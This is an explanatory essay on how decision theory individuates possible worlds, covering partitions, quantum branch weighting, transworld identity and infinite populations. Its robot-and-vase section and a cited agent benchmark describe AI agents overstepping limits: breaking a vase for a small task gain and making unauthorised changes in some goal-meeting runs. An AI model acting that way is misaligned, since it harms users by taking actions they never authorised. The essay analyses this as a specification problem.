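# What "the same world" means when we say what an agent wants

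## What is a preference between worlds?

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. It describes an agent, whether a person, a firm or a machine, by what the agent believes and which ways the world could turn out it prefers. Such a description needs a rule for when two ways the world could turn out count as the same. Philosophers call this individuation. The rule is rarely stated, but changing it can turn an agent with a firm preference into one with no preference. The problem is an old one in metaphysics and the theory of rational choice, and it matters in practice to anyone who writes down an objective for an artificial intelligence (AI) system.

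### Worlds, preferences and numbers

A possible world is a complete way things could be, covering the whole of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea with the example of Anne, who is sitting at her desk. Her situation is part of a larger one, the house, which is part of the neighbourhood, and so on until some situation includes everything. That situation is the actual world, and each other complete way history could have gone is another possible world. Metaphysicians disagree over whether worlds are concrete universes or something more like descriptions, but the definitions that follow work on either view.

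A preference is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) takes weak preference as the basic notion. An agent weakly prefers A to B when it finds A at least as desirable as B. It strictly prefers A to B when it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, and it is indifferent when it weakly prefers each to the other. Indifference is therefore a judgement that the two are equally good, which is different from having no view.

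A utility function represents these comparisons with numbers, giving a higher number to the option the agent strictly prefers and equal numbers to options it is indifferent between. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent can compare every pair and its weak preferences are transitive, meaning that if C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. So far only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 would represent the same preferences as 1, 2, 300.

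Decision theorists use lotteries to measure how much better one thing is than another. A lottery is an option that yields one of several prizes with stated probabilities. Suppose you like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If you are indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the weighted sum 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4. The scale is arbitrary, as with temperature, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would represent the same preferences.

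In real choices, the probabilities are seldom given. The usual way to describe such choices, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, uses states, acts and outcomes. A state is a feature of the world outside the agent's control, an act is something the agent can do, and an outcome is what an act leads to in a given state.

| | It stays dry | It rains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella at home | a delightful walk | a soaking |
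| Take the umbrella | a pleasant walk | a pleasant walk |

If each state has a probability and each outcome has a utility, an act has an expected utility, just as a lottery does. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing whether to spend a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. A year on the boat has a utility of 200 without storm damage and 20 with it, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. The boat's expected utility is 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110, which is higher than the 100 for staying at home.

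Thoma goes on to call this table hopelessly underspecified, since she would also care whether she had enough money for the year. Suppose an undamaged year is worth 200 if the money lasts but 60 if it runs short, which happens with probability 1/4 whether or not the hull is damaged. An undamaged year is then worth 0.75 · 200 + 0.25 · 60 = 165 on average, choosing the boat is worth 0.5 · 165 + 0.5 · 20 = 92.5, and she should stay at home. Her tastes and the risk at sea are the same as before. The advice changes because the second table records one more difference between worlds, where the first gave a single number to years she values quite differently.

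### Sorting worlds into outcomes

The umbrella table lists two different possibilities as one outcome, "a pleasant walk": walking under an open umbrella in the rain and carrying a closed one in dry weather. This is harmless for most walkers, but someone who loves the sound of rain on the umbrella would need a separate entry for each.

An individuation rule specifies, for every pair of worlds w and v, whether they count as the same outcome. We write w ~ v when they do. The rule has to be an equivalence relation: w ~ w for every world w; if w ~ v, then v ~ w; and if w ~ v and v ~ x, then w ~ x. These conditions guarantee that the worlds fall into classes that don't overlap. If two classes shared a world, every member of each would count as the same as that world, and therefore as the same as every member of the other, so the two would be one class. A division that puts each world in exactly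 one class is called a partition. Any yes-or-no fact gives a simple partition. For example, "It rains in Oslo on 1 May 2030" puts the worlds where that is true in one class and the rest in another.

The philosopher David Lewis used the same device to explain what a statement is about. In *Things qua truthmakers*, Lewis (2003) observes that two worlds are alike with respect to styrofoam if they have the same kind of styrofoam at the same places and times, however much they differ in other ways. This likeness divides the worlds into groups, and the subject matter of styrofoam can be that partition, "or equivalently an equivalence relation on worlds". Since styrofoam is a plastic, worlds that match in all their plastic also match in their styrofoam, but worlds that match in their styrofoam may differ in other plastics. The partition by plastic is therefore finer. Outcomes can likewise be coarser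 or finer, depending on how many differences between worlds they ignore.

Let u be a utility function on outcomes, and write [w] for the class that contains w. The utility of a world is the utility of its class, U(w) = u([w]). If w ~ v, then [w] = [v], so U(w) = U(v) and the agent is indifferent between the two worlds. Changing u cannot alter this indifference without a different partition. The expected utility of a lottery over worlds also depends only on the total probability it gives to each class, so moving all the probability in a class from its most pleasant world to its most dreadful one leaves the expected utility unchanged.

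### The robot and the vase

Suppose we tell a household robot to tidy the living room and leave everything else the same. A vase stands on the floor between the robot and a heap of toys. If we consider only whether the room ends up tidy and whether the vase ends up whole, there are four possible worlds. (Each is really a large class of worlds, since "tidy, vase whole" leaves open the weather and the rest of history, but we can treat each as one world here.) At least three ways of sorting these four worlds into outcomes arguably fit the instruction.

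| What outcomes record | Classes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tidiness only | {tidy and whole, tidy and broken}; {untidy and whole, untidy and broken} | The robot is indifferent to the vase |
| Tidiness and the vase | Each of the four worlds alone | The robot can rank the four in any order |
| Whether the whole instruction succeeded | {tidy and whole}; {the other three} | The vase counts only while full success is still possible |

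Suppose the robot can now choose between two routes. If it goes round the vase, it finishes before the family comes home with probability 0.90. If it goes straight through, it certainly breaks the vase and finishes in time with probability 0.95. If outcomes record only tidiness, worth 1 for tidy and 0 for untidy, the expected utilities are 0.90 and 0.95, so the robot goes through the vase. A gain of five percentage points is enough because the outcomes don't record the vase, so breaking it doesn't reduce expected utility.

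With the finer outcomes, the robot can care about the vase, in the sense that worlds with and without it can have different utilities. Suppose a broken vase lowers utility by c, whether the room is tidy or not. Going round is still worth 0.90 and going through is worth 0.95 − c, so the robot goes round whenever c is greater than 0.05. But the finer partition doesn't require c to be positive, so someone still has to specify that preference. If c is 0, the robot behaves as it did before, and if c is negative, it would break the vase for its own sake.

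The remaining rule records only full success, which looks like the most literal reading of the instruction. It sends the robot round the vase, since going through it makes success impossible. But if the family comes home while half the toys are still on the floor, full success is out of reach. All the worlds still possible are then in the same class, so the robot has no reason to spare the vase on its way back to the charger.

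The vase is a standard example in AI safety research. It comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. They warn that an objective about one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", and that the agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. They add that a designer worried about the vase can penalise breaking it, but may have no feasible way to list everything else that could go wrong. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) uses a simulated room that also has a vase in the robot's path, and the agent that follows only the reward its designers specified walks over the vase.

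Thoma reports a test from the decision theorist James Joyce for detecting in advance that a set of outcomes is too coarse. An outcome is underspecified if the agent would strictly prefer it with some further circumstance to the same outcome without that circumstance. By this test, "the room is tidy" is underspecified for the owner, who would much rather have the room tidy with the vase whole. But the test does not reveal the omission for a robot whose utilities attach only to tidiness, because that robot has no preference about the vase. One can see what was left out only by comparing the robot's preferences with those of someone who cares about the vase.

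Present-day software agents give a rough counterpart. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with two separate specifications: the conditions that meet the user's goal, and the changes the user has authorised. Across eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also made an unauthorised change. This figure includes 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks on which the model should have asked a question first, and which set no goal for a run to fail. On the other 156 tasks, the share was 4.1%. A score for task success groups these runs with those that made no unauthorised change, and the second specification separates them. The people who score the runs choose this partition, and the result does not show what utility function, if any, a language model has.

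Language can also draw the line between worlds in the wrong place. In *From Language to Action* (2026), robot agents were asked to put all the objects away on the shelf, and many of the models driving them tried to shelve a large television. Someone who says "all the objects" in a living room means a class of worlds in which the television stays where it is.

### Three questions in "the same world"

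"Leave everything else the same" sounds like a single demand. Talk of "the same world" in fact covers three questions.

One question is whether two descriptions pick out the same possibility. The robot's log lists object 7 at certain coordinates, and the owner says that the blue vase is by the window. If these are two labels for one state of affairs, an agent that ranks one above the other is ranking a thing above itself. Lewis declines to take a side on a harder question from metaphysics, whether two worlds could match in every respect and still be distinct.

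Another question is whether two agents inhabit the same world. The owner and the robot do, since they stand in the same room. The chapter *David Lewis, On the Plurality of Worlds* explains that, on Lewis's theory, the inhabitants of a world belong together because they are related in space and time, or in some closely analogous way. Two agents in the same world can still partition the possible worlds differently. The robot's partition may not distinguish worlds by what happens to the vase, as the owner's does.

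Finally, one can ask whether two possibilities are alike apart from the thing wanted. An other-things-equal preference, which is a preference for one feature over its absence when everything else is held the same, depends on the answer. In the four-world example, "tidy and whole" and "untidy and whole" differ only in tidiness. Complete worlds never differ in just one feature. If the toys are in their box, then the robot's battery is also lower, the air has moved, and the owner will remember a different evening. "Everything else" therefore has to mean everything on some list, and that list is another partition. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant part of the room or a constantly changing one depending on how the robot's designers represent the room's state.

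We can state the choice of list exactly by using a partition Q that groups together worlds that match in everything else. An agent prefers tidiness, other things equal, if it strictly prefers w to v whenever w is tidy, v is untidy and the two are in the same class of Q. Suppose Q groups worlds by the state of the vase. The robot with penalty c for a broken vase then has this preference at every value of c, since 1 is greater than 0 when the vase is intact and 1 − c is greater than −c when it is broken. So we can't tell from the preference alone whether the robot would sacrifice the vase to get the room tidy, which it would if c were below 1. If Q instead puts every world in a class of its own, no tidy world shares a class with an untidy one, so every agent meets the condition, including one that hates tidy rooms. If Q puts all worlds in one class, an agent meets the condition only if it prefers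 every tidy world to every untidy one, whatever happens to the vase, the cat or the house.

The three questions can have different answers in a single evening. When the robot goes around the vase and finishes in time, the owner and the robot inhabit the same world, which is tidy with the vase whole. The world in which the robot went straight through the vase is a different possibility. On the owner's list of what matters, the two worlds differ only in the vase, but for a robot that records only tidiness, they are the same outcome.

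## What counts as one world, and when are two worlds different?

On David Lewis's theory, the owner and the robot are in the same world because they are related in space and time, and the Moon and the Roman Empire are in that world for the same reason. Lewis held that other possible worlds are universes as concrete as ours, and that things in different worlds have no relation to each other in space or time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity* explains that Lewis took "actual" to work like "here", so the inhabitants of every world are right to call their own world actual.

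A rival group of theories treats possible worlds as abstract. On these theories, a world is a state of affairs that could obtain and is maximal, meaning that it either guarantees or rules out every other state of affairs. The vase's being whole is not maximal, because it leaves the weather open. A maximal state of affairs settles the weather in every town on every day. Its parts need no special relation to each other, as long as the whole is maximal and could obtain.

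The two approaches can give different counts of worlds. Imagine two universes that are unrelated in space and time, one with a happy population and the other with a miserable one. On Lewis's theory these are two worlds, and no world contains both. On the abstract theory, a single maximal state of affairs can include the existence of both. Someone who cares about both populations can rank the pair as one outcome, perhaps below a pair in which everyone is moderately content. On Lewis's theory, that person is ranking collections of worlds.

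### One branch or all of them?

In physics, a version of this question may not be hypothetical. An electron can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as "spin up" and "spin down". According to the textbook theory, measuring it produces one of the two results at random, and a formula called the Born rule gives the probability of each. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping this special treatment of measurement and applying the same deterministic equation to everything, including the measuring device and the person who reads it.

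Suppose the electron starts in the state a|up⟩ + b|down⟩. After the measurement, the electron, the device and the observer are together in a combination of two states. In the state with coefficient a, the device shows "up" and the observer sees "up". The state with coefficient b contains the opposite result. Interaction with the surroundings then almost eliminates interference between the two states, a process called decoherence, and each evolves as if the other did not exist. These two states are called branches. The weight of a branch is the squared size of its coefficient, |a|² or |b|², and the weights add up to 1.

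Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, follows a tradition that counts each branch as a "world". Lewis's test arguably gives a different answer, since two branches that follow the same measurement share a past. If Everett was right, a complete history includes every branch, so we can call the whole structure a branching world and keep "branch" for its parts.

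Whether we call each branch or the whole branching structure a "world" matters less than which of them we treat as an outcome. A bet on the electron produces a prize in one branch and no prize in the other, and both branches are certain to exist. An agent can assign utilities to the branches and combine them by some rule, or it can assign a utility directly to the whole branching world.

### Weighting branches like probabilities

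The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent must combine branches by weight, as if the weights were probabilities. The philosopher David Wallace later developed the argument into a formal proof. Both use Savage's framework of states, acts and outcomes but replace uncertain states with branches, so that an act assigns a prize to each branch.

In Greaves's account, the argument depends on the usual axioms of decision theory and two further assumptions. Physicality is the assumption that an agent is indifferent between two descriptions of the same physical situation. Measurement Neutrality is the assumption that an agent is indifferent between two bets that involve the same quantity, initial state and prizes, however the device carries out the measurement.

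The argument starts with two branches of equal weight, "up" and "down". One bet pays a prize on "up", and another pays the same prize on "down". *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi 2018) examines a version of the proof in which the agent can destroy every record of which result earned the prize. Both bets then end in the same physical state, with a prize in half of the total weight and no prize in the other half. An agent whose preferences depend only on the final state must be indifferent between the bets, so "up" and "down" count equally, at 1/2 each. Similar reasoning gives 1/n to each of n branches of equal weight.

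Now let "up" have weight 2/3 and "down" 1/3. An experimenter can link the electron to a second system so that the measurement produces three branches of equal weight, two with "up" and one with "down". Each of the three counts for 1/3, so "up" counts for 2/3. Measurement Neutrality extends this result to a direct measurement without the second system, because both procedures measure the same spin. In general, if "up" has weight m/n, a bet with prize c₁ on "up" and prize c₂ on "down" has the value

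[m · V(c₁) + (n − m) · V(c₂)] / n,

where V is the value of a prize. Further steps cover weights that are not fractions.

Someone who counts branches would object to using Measurement Neutrality here. A direct measurement seems to produce one "up" branch and one "down" branch, both equally real, so they would say each should count for 1/2. Greaves answers that there is no definite number of branches. Decoherence picks them out only approximately, and how finely to divide them is an arbitrary choice.

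Suppose an electron's spin is measured, with equal weights for "up" and "down." One physicist describes the result as one "up" branch and one "down" branch. Another divides the "up" branch into five according to where a stray air molecule ended up, and gives each a weight of 1/10. If we count branches, the share of "up" rises from 1/2 to 5/6. Its total weight stays at 1/2 however finely the branches are divided.

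If every result is certain to occur, then on Greaves's view the weights are a "caring measure", which is how much an agent cares about each branch. Suppose Alice is about to measure an electron and knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". Greaves argues that Alice has nothing to be uncertain about. (After the measurement but before looking, each successor can wonder which branch she is in, a question that calls for centred worlds.) But Alice has the same reason to care about each successor that anyone has to care about their own future.

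Greaves illustrates this with a form you can sign before a spin measurement. If you sign, your "up" successor has to eat olives, which you hate, and your "down" successor gets chocolate. If you don't sign, neither eats anything. If olives have utility −1, eating nothing 0 and chocolate 1, signing is worth the weight of "down" minus the weight of "up", so you should sign if "down" has more than half the weight. The calculation is the same as for an ordinary bet, but you are balancing the interests of two people who will both exist.

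Greaves defends caring about branches in proportion to their weight as something close to a basic principle. The case for it is that counting branches fails and another systematic rule is very hard to find. She does not claim that the proof would convince a sceptic. Without uncertainty, she sees little independent reason to accept Measurement Neutrality, since people might well care how a device splits them.

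### Valuing the whole branching world

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, finds other decision rules by dropping the assumption that everything of value lies inside a branch. He argues that agents can have preferences about whatever exists ("Where goes ontology, there a possible preference"). In a single world governed by chance, a person either wins a bet or loses it. In a branching world, the winner and the loser both exist, so an agent can also have preferences about how they compare.

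A gamble gives utility 1 in one branch and 0 in another of equal weight, while a sure alternative gives 0.45 in both. One agent values a branching world at the mean utility of its branches. Another subtracts from that mean 0.2 times the gap between the best and worst branches.

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Mean | Mean − 0.2 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Sure alternative | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

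The first agent gambles and the second refuses. The second agent knows exactly which branching world each act will produce, and it refuses because it values the world without the gamble more, not because it fears risk. Expected utility theory allows this choice.

If there are no branches and a fair coin decides the result, each possible world contains either the 1 or the 0, so neither has a gap. The second agent then gambles, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.5. Its choice therefore depends on a question in physics. If it gives probability p to Everett being right, and measures value on the same scale in both cases, the gamble is worth (1 − p) · 0.5 + p · 0.3 = 0.5 − 0.2p. It refuses when p is greater than 1/4.

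Price thinks that such preferences could be reasonable, because choosing for many branches resembles choosing for a group of people. He imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to copy his remaining leg, and he likes the idea until he learns that they will copy all of him, take the leg from the copy and leave a legless twin. Hearing that the twin will live in a branch with very low weight doesn't reassure him. Maximising a weighted sum always allows a large loss for one individual if enough others gain a little, and many people reject that principle when they divide goods within a group.

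On some ideas of fairness, an outcome can be worse even though it is better for some people and worse for no one. Price compares leaving $1,000 to each of seven children with leaving $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would think the second will worse, although six children get more and none gets less. The agent in the table does not go that far. It values two branches of equal weight with utilities a and b, where a is the larger, at 0.5(a + b) − 0.2(a − b) = 0.3a + 0.7b. An improvement in either branch always raises this value, and an equal improvement raises it more in the worse branch.

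This agent does violate independence between branches. Suppose an earlier measurement has divided the world into two halves of equal weight. In the left half the gamble goes ahead whatever the agent does, so a quarter of the total weight gets 1 and another quarter gets 0. In the right half the agent can choose. The gap across the whole world is 1 whichever option it picks. If the agent takes 0.45 in the right half, the mean is 0.475 and the value is 0.275. If it gambles, the mean is 0.5 and the value is 0.3. So it accepts a gamble that it would refuse if the left half didn't exist.

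Wallace presents Diachronic Consistency, one of his axioms, as a ban on conflicts between an agent and its later selves. Mandolesi shows that it also stops an agent from taking other branches into account when it decides what to do in one. This is a substantial demand on someone who believes the other branches are real.

Greaves had already considered agents with arbitrary rankings of branching worlds. She compares them to agents with arbitrary rankings of lotteries. Such preferences may be consistent, but decision theorists still accept the axioms they break. Price replies that the cases differ because only one prize from an ordinary lottery ever exists. Greaves also suggested, in a panel discussion that Price reports, that fairness applies between different people, whereas all of Alice's successors are Alice. Price thinks this makes no difference, because a decision depends on what the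 agent cares about at the time, which may or may not include whether the people affected are its own future selves.

Price seems right that consistency alone does not force an agent to maximise the weighted mean. But the physics poses a problem for the alternative in the table. Mandolesi points out that quantum states tend to spread, so almost every macroscopic history occurs somewhere with a tiny weight. Every act would then leave some branch at the top of the scale and some branch at the bottom. The gap between the best and worst branches would be nearly the same for all acts, so the agent would still choose by the mean.

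It could avoid this by using the average difference between branches, counting each branch by its weight. It would then need a reason to treat low-weight branches as less important, and Price argues that nobody has given one. We usually ignore an unlikely victim because we are confident that he won't exist, but the victim in a low-weight branch does exist.

### What Wallace's rewards leave out

Mandolesi finds Wallace's proof mostly correct mathematically but doubts that rationality requires its axioms. Several of his objections concern individuation. Wallace sorts physical states into "rewards", and an agent is supposed to care only about which reward it is in. Each reward therefore has to include all the states the agent regards as equally good and reflect everything the agent cares about.

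One of Wallace's axioms, Reward Availability, is roughly that an agent can get from any branch to any reward. Wallace defends it by saying that "envelopes of cash can always be given to people". This would be a good defence if rewards were sums of money, but an agent might also dislike branching itself, in which case having $100 before a split and having $100 after it count as different rewards. To get back to the earlier reward, the agent might have to undo the split, which another of Wallace's conditions forbids.

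Wallace adds a further restriction by representing each reward as a subspace, so any superposition of two states in a reward belongs to the same reward. Suppose an agent doesn't mind whether it has tea in every branch or coffee in every branch. If those two states belong to one reward, the agent must value having tea in some branches and coffee in others just as much. Mandolesi mentions a rule from the philosopher Adam Elga that gives value to variety, and an agent that followed it could prefer the mixture.

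Mandolesi also questions the step in which the agent destroys the record of a bet. For the two bets to end in the same state, they have to match in every microscopic detail, including any trace left in the surroundings. Destroying the record doesn't remove all these traces, because the agent can't retrieve every photon that bounced off the record. Wallace relies on such lasting traces to explain why branches don't merge again.

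The theorem still shows that branch weights act as probabilities for agents who satisfy the axioms. But an agent that cares about variety or inequality across branches has preferences that Wallace's rewards leave out. The proof gives that agent no reason to change those preferences, just as the robot whose outcomes included only tidiness had no reason to go around the vase.

### The same thing in another world

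When we compare two worlds, we also need to know whether the same individuals appear in both. Philosophers call this the question of transworld identity. For example, the owner of a broken vase may wish it had survived, and her wish seems to be about a world in which that very vase is whole.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Clover, a cow with four legs who could have had three. If worlds are concrete universes and Clover is literally part of two of them, does she have four legs or seven? Lewis concluded that each individual exists in only one world. What makes it true that Clover could have had three legs is that another world contains a three-legged counterpart, a cow that resembles her in the right way. (Similarity between whole worlds is a separate matter.)

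Those who treat worlds as abstract can accept transworld identity more easily. For them, "Clover exists in that world with three legs" means only that if that state of affairs had obtained, Clover would have existed and had three legs. The usual account of how one cow can have four legs in this world and three in another compares worlds to times. Bertrand Russell was unmarried in 1873 and married in 1950, and both facts are true of one man. The comparison is meant to answer the objection that a four-legged cow and a three-legged cow can't be identical because identical things share all their properties.

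Anyone who cares about a particular object has to decide what makes something in another world its counterpart. Suppose the owner wants her grandmother's vase to be whole, and consider a world in which a burglar smashed it years ago and left a perfect replica in its place. Her vase is whole in that world if its counterpart is the object that looks most like it and stands in the same spot, but it is in pieces if its counterpart must have the same origin. The world's utility can be very different depending on which standard she uses. Using transworld identity instead of counterparts doesn't avoid the problem, because she still has to decide which object in the other world, if any, is her vase.

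Cases in which two individuals are exactly alike are harder. Kment, in *Haecceitism, Chance, and Counterfactuals* (2012), imagines a world that contains only two particles, A and B, which have all the same qualities. Either could disappear while the other goes on existing. Haecceitists count A's disappearance and B's disappearance as two possibilities, because they think two worlds can differ solely in which individual plays which role. Anti-haecceitists say these are one possibility under two descriptions, since every qualitative fact is the same in both.

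Anti-haecceitists can use counterpart theory to explain how both descriptions can be correct. In the single world they accept, one particle disappears and the other remains, and each is a counterpart of both A and B. We can therefore describe that world truly by saying that A disappears or by saying that B does.

Kment thinks that anti-haecceitism leads to absurd results about chance. Suppose that exactly one of two particles, A and B, will disappear, and that each has a chance of 1/2 of disappearing. A haecceitist can assign a chance of 1/2 to a world in which A disappears and 1/2 to a world in which B does. An anti-haecceitist recognizes only one world here, which must have a chance of 1. But A disappears in that world, so A apparently has a chance of 1 of disappearing, and by the same reasoning so does B. Anti-haecceitists could construct finer-grained entities out of worlds and assign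 chances to those. Kment replies that if those entities play the role we expect possible worlds to play, we should call them possible worlds and accept haecceitism.

The answer to this dispute affects what an agent can prefer. Suppose the particles are instead two people, Ana and Ben, who are alike in every quality and relation except that one will receive a prize. If Ana's winning and Ben's winning are the same world, no agent can prefer one to the other, because that would mean preferring a world to itself. If they are different worlds, an agent can prefer one but doesn't have to. Someone who thinks names shouldn't affect what people receive can accept that the worlds are distinct and still value them equally.

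### Infinitely many people

We can ignore names and still care about each person when the population is finite, but these two attitudes can conflict when there are infinitely many people. Suppose two worlds contain the same people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world E, everyone with an even number is happy and has utility 1, and the others have utility 0. In world F, only those whose numbers are multiples of four are happy.

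| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| World F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |

A person-by-person comparison ranks E higher. Nobody is worse off in E than in F, and persons 2, 6, 10 and so on are better off.

If we ignore how people are numbered and compare only how many are happy and how many are not, E and F are the same. We can pair each happy person in E with a happy person in F by matching person 2 with person 4, person 4 with person 8, and in general person 2k with person 4k. We can also pair the unhappy people in order, so that 1, 3, 5, 7 in E go with 1, 2, 3, 5 in F, and so on. Everyone in each world then has exactly one partner, who has the same utility. F is therefore E with the people renumbered, and an agent that is indifferent to relabelling must rank the two equally.

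No agent can have both attitudes here, since it would have to prefer E to F and also be indifferent between them. If only the first eight people existed, there would be no conflict, because four would be happy in E and two in F, so no relabelling could turn E into F.

In an infinite population, the proportion of happy people depends on the order in which we count them. So we can't show that E is better than F by pointing out that half of the people in E are happy, compared with a quarter in F. If we list the people in F as 4, 1, 8, 2, 12, 3 and so on, every other person is happy, and the proportion is a half.

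So it matters what the numbers are. If they are house numbers on an endless street, E has a happy person in every second house and F in every fourth. This difference is qualitative, so even an anti-haecceitist can count E and F as two worlds. If the numbers are only names and the people otherwise differ only in happiness, an anti-haecceitist has to say that E and F are the same world. A haecceitist can say they are different worlds, and then has to decide whether the difference matters.

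*Hare on Infinite Worlds* (2016) summarises an argument by the philosopher Caspar Hare that makes it difficult to keep the person-by-person comparison while rejecting indifference to relabelling. Hare assumes that anyone could have been very slightly different in any respect. We can then build a long chain of worlds in which a person changes slightly from each world to the next, until someone quite different occupies their place. Each person has a counterpart in the next world, but the person at the start is not a counterpart of the person at the end.

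Suppose that, at each step in a sequence of worlds, nobody is worse off than their counterpart in the previous world and someone is better off. A benevolent agent prefers each world to the one before it. If its preferences are transitive, it also prefers the last world to the first, even though different people may have the good lives. Hare concludes that benevolence towards particular people commits us to preferring one world to another whenever we can pair their people so that nobody in the preferred world is worse off than their counterpart and someone is better off.

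In an infinite world, this conclusion has the alarming consequence that a world can be better than itself. Suppose the people are numbered by the integers, with everyone from 1 upwards at utility 2 and everyone from 0 downwards at utility 1. If we pair each person with the next person up, nobody's partner is worse off than they are, and person 0, who has utility 1, has a partner with utility 2, so the world is better than itself by Hare's principle.

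To avoid this, we have to give up either transitivity, benevolence towards particular people, or the claim that such chains exist. Hare considers the reply that benevolence still makes sense because the world might be finite, but thinks this is a fragile basis for good will.

Unequal concern would at least restore a definite ranking of E and F. Let the happiness of person n count for 1/2ⁿ. World E is then worth 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, and world F is worth 1/16 + 1/256 + … = 1/15. This ranking agrees with the person-by-person comparison, but the weights are hard to justify. Person 1 counts for 1/2, as much as everybody else put together, only because that person was assigned the number 1.

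### Caring about some worlds more than others

Greaves's caring measure applies to the branches of one branching world. The cryptographer Wei Dai and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant have proposed a similar idea for possible worlds in general. In the usual theory, the expected utility of an act a is the sum over worlds w of

c(w) · u(a, w),

where u(a, w) is the utility of act a in world w, and c(w) is the probability that w is the actual world. On their proposal, we can instead read c(w) as the degree to which the agent cares about what happens in w. There need not be one special world whose identity the agent is trying to guess.

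We can't determine which reading is correct from choices alone, because choices depend only on the product of the weight c and the utility u. Suppose an agent gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two worlds, and a prize has utility 1 in each. Another agent gives both worlds a weight of 0.5, but values everything in the first world 1.6 times as much as the first agent does, and everything in the second 0.4 times as much. The products are 0.8 and 0.2 for both agents, so they will always make the same choices. One could describe the first agent as confident in the first world and the second agent as partial to it.

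In simple cases, an agent of this kind behaves just as if it had learned from experience, even though what it sees gives it little reason to change its weights. Seeing rain is a good reason to doubt that the day is dry, but hardly a reason to care less about people in dry worlds. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.6 to a dry world, 0.3 to a world with a shower and 0.1 to a world with a storm. Once it sees rain, its act has no effect on the dry world, so only the weights 0.3 and 0.1 affect its choice. An agent that ruled out the dry world would have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which are in the same ratio of three to one.

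A more serious difficulty is that a complete possible world already includes what the agent does. If all possible worlds are real, there is a world in which the robot breaks the vase and a world in which it doesn't, whatever any particular robot decides. The caring weights therefore have to attach to something less complete, such as Savage's states, which leave the act open. Everett's branches are easier to handle in this respect. Greaves points out that an agent who chooses between two quantum gambles brings about the branches of the chosen gamble only. (Price has doubts even about this, since there will be some branches of low weight in which the agent fails to carry out its choice.)

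Price's question about low-weight victims also applies here. If the people in another world are as real as we are, giving that world a low weight doesn't mean we doubt that they suffer, so the low weight needs some other justification. Physics provides the weights for branches, but nothing comparable fixes them for possible worlds. We could give simpler worlds more weight, but how simple a world is depends on the language we use to describe it.

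The proposal also makes some mistakes impossible. If someone spends their savings on lottery tickets because they expect to win, evidence about the odds could correct their false belief. But if they do it because they care almost exclusively about the worlds in which they win, they have no false belief to correct.

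## Can worlds count as the same because they overlap enough?

Any two complete histories in which the robot tidies the room will probably differ in at least a few molecules of air, so we might relax the standard and count two worlds as the same when they overlap enough. "Overlap" could mean that the worlds share most of their facts, that two agents consider mostly the same worlds possible, or that the worlds match in everything except the thing an agent wants, as an other-things-equal preference requires.

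### Worlds that agree on most facts

Suppose the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions describe each world completely, every combination of answers is possible, and two worlds count as the same if they agree on at least 95 answers. In world A, every answer is yes. In world B, the first five answers are no and the rest are yes. In world C, the first ten are no and the rest are yes. A counts as the same as B, and B as the same as C, but A and C agree on only 90 answers, so they count as different. The relation is not transitive, so it doesn't sort worlds into separate classes.

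If an agent treats such pairs as the same outcome, it has to give both worlds in each pair the same utility. By changing up to five answers at a time, we can get from any world to any other in at most 20 steps. Utility stays the same at every step, so all worlds have the same utility and the agent is indifferent between them, even though each world counts as the same as only about 79 million others out of roughly 10³⁰.

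A stricter threshold only makes the chain longer. If worlds must agree on 99 facts, the chain takes up to 100 steps instead of 20. The threshold gives a partition only at 100, where no two different worlds count as the same, or at 0, where all worlds do.

Any partition with at least two classes has to separate some worlds that are almost alike. If we turn a world in one class into a world in another by changing one fact at a time, at least one of those changes must cross from one class to another. The worlds just before and after that change differ in only one fact. If that fact is whether the cat is alive, the owner has good reason to put the two worlds in different classes.

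A weaker rule would say that changing five facts or fewer may alter utility by at most 1. This rule is consistent, though it doesn't partition the worlds. But under it no single fact can change utility by more than 1, on a scale that can run from 0 to 20, so an owner who cares about the cat more than that breaks the rule.

Another response is to let indifference be intransitive. An agent might like "yes" answers but prefer one world to another only if the first has at least six more of them. This agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but it prefers A to C. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the two indifferences would require A and C to have the same utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes a helpful distinction that the logician Sören Halldén drew in 1957. Two things are equally good in a negative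 sense if neither is better than the other, and in a positive sense if they also compare in the same way with every third thing.

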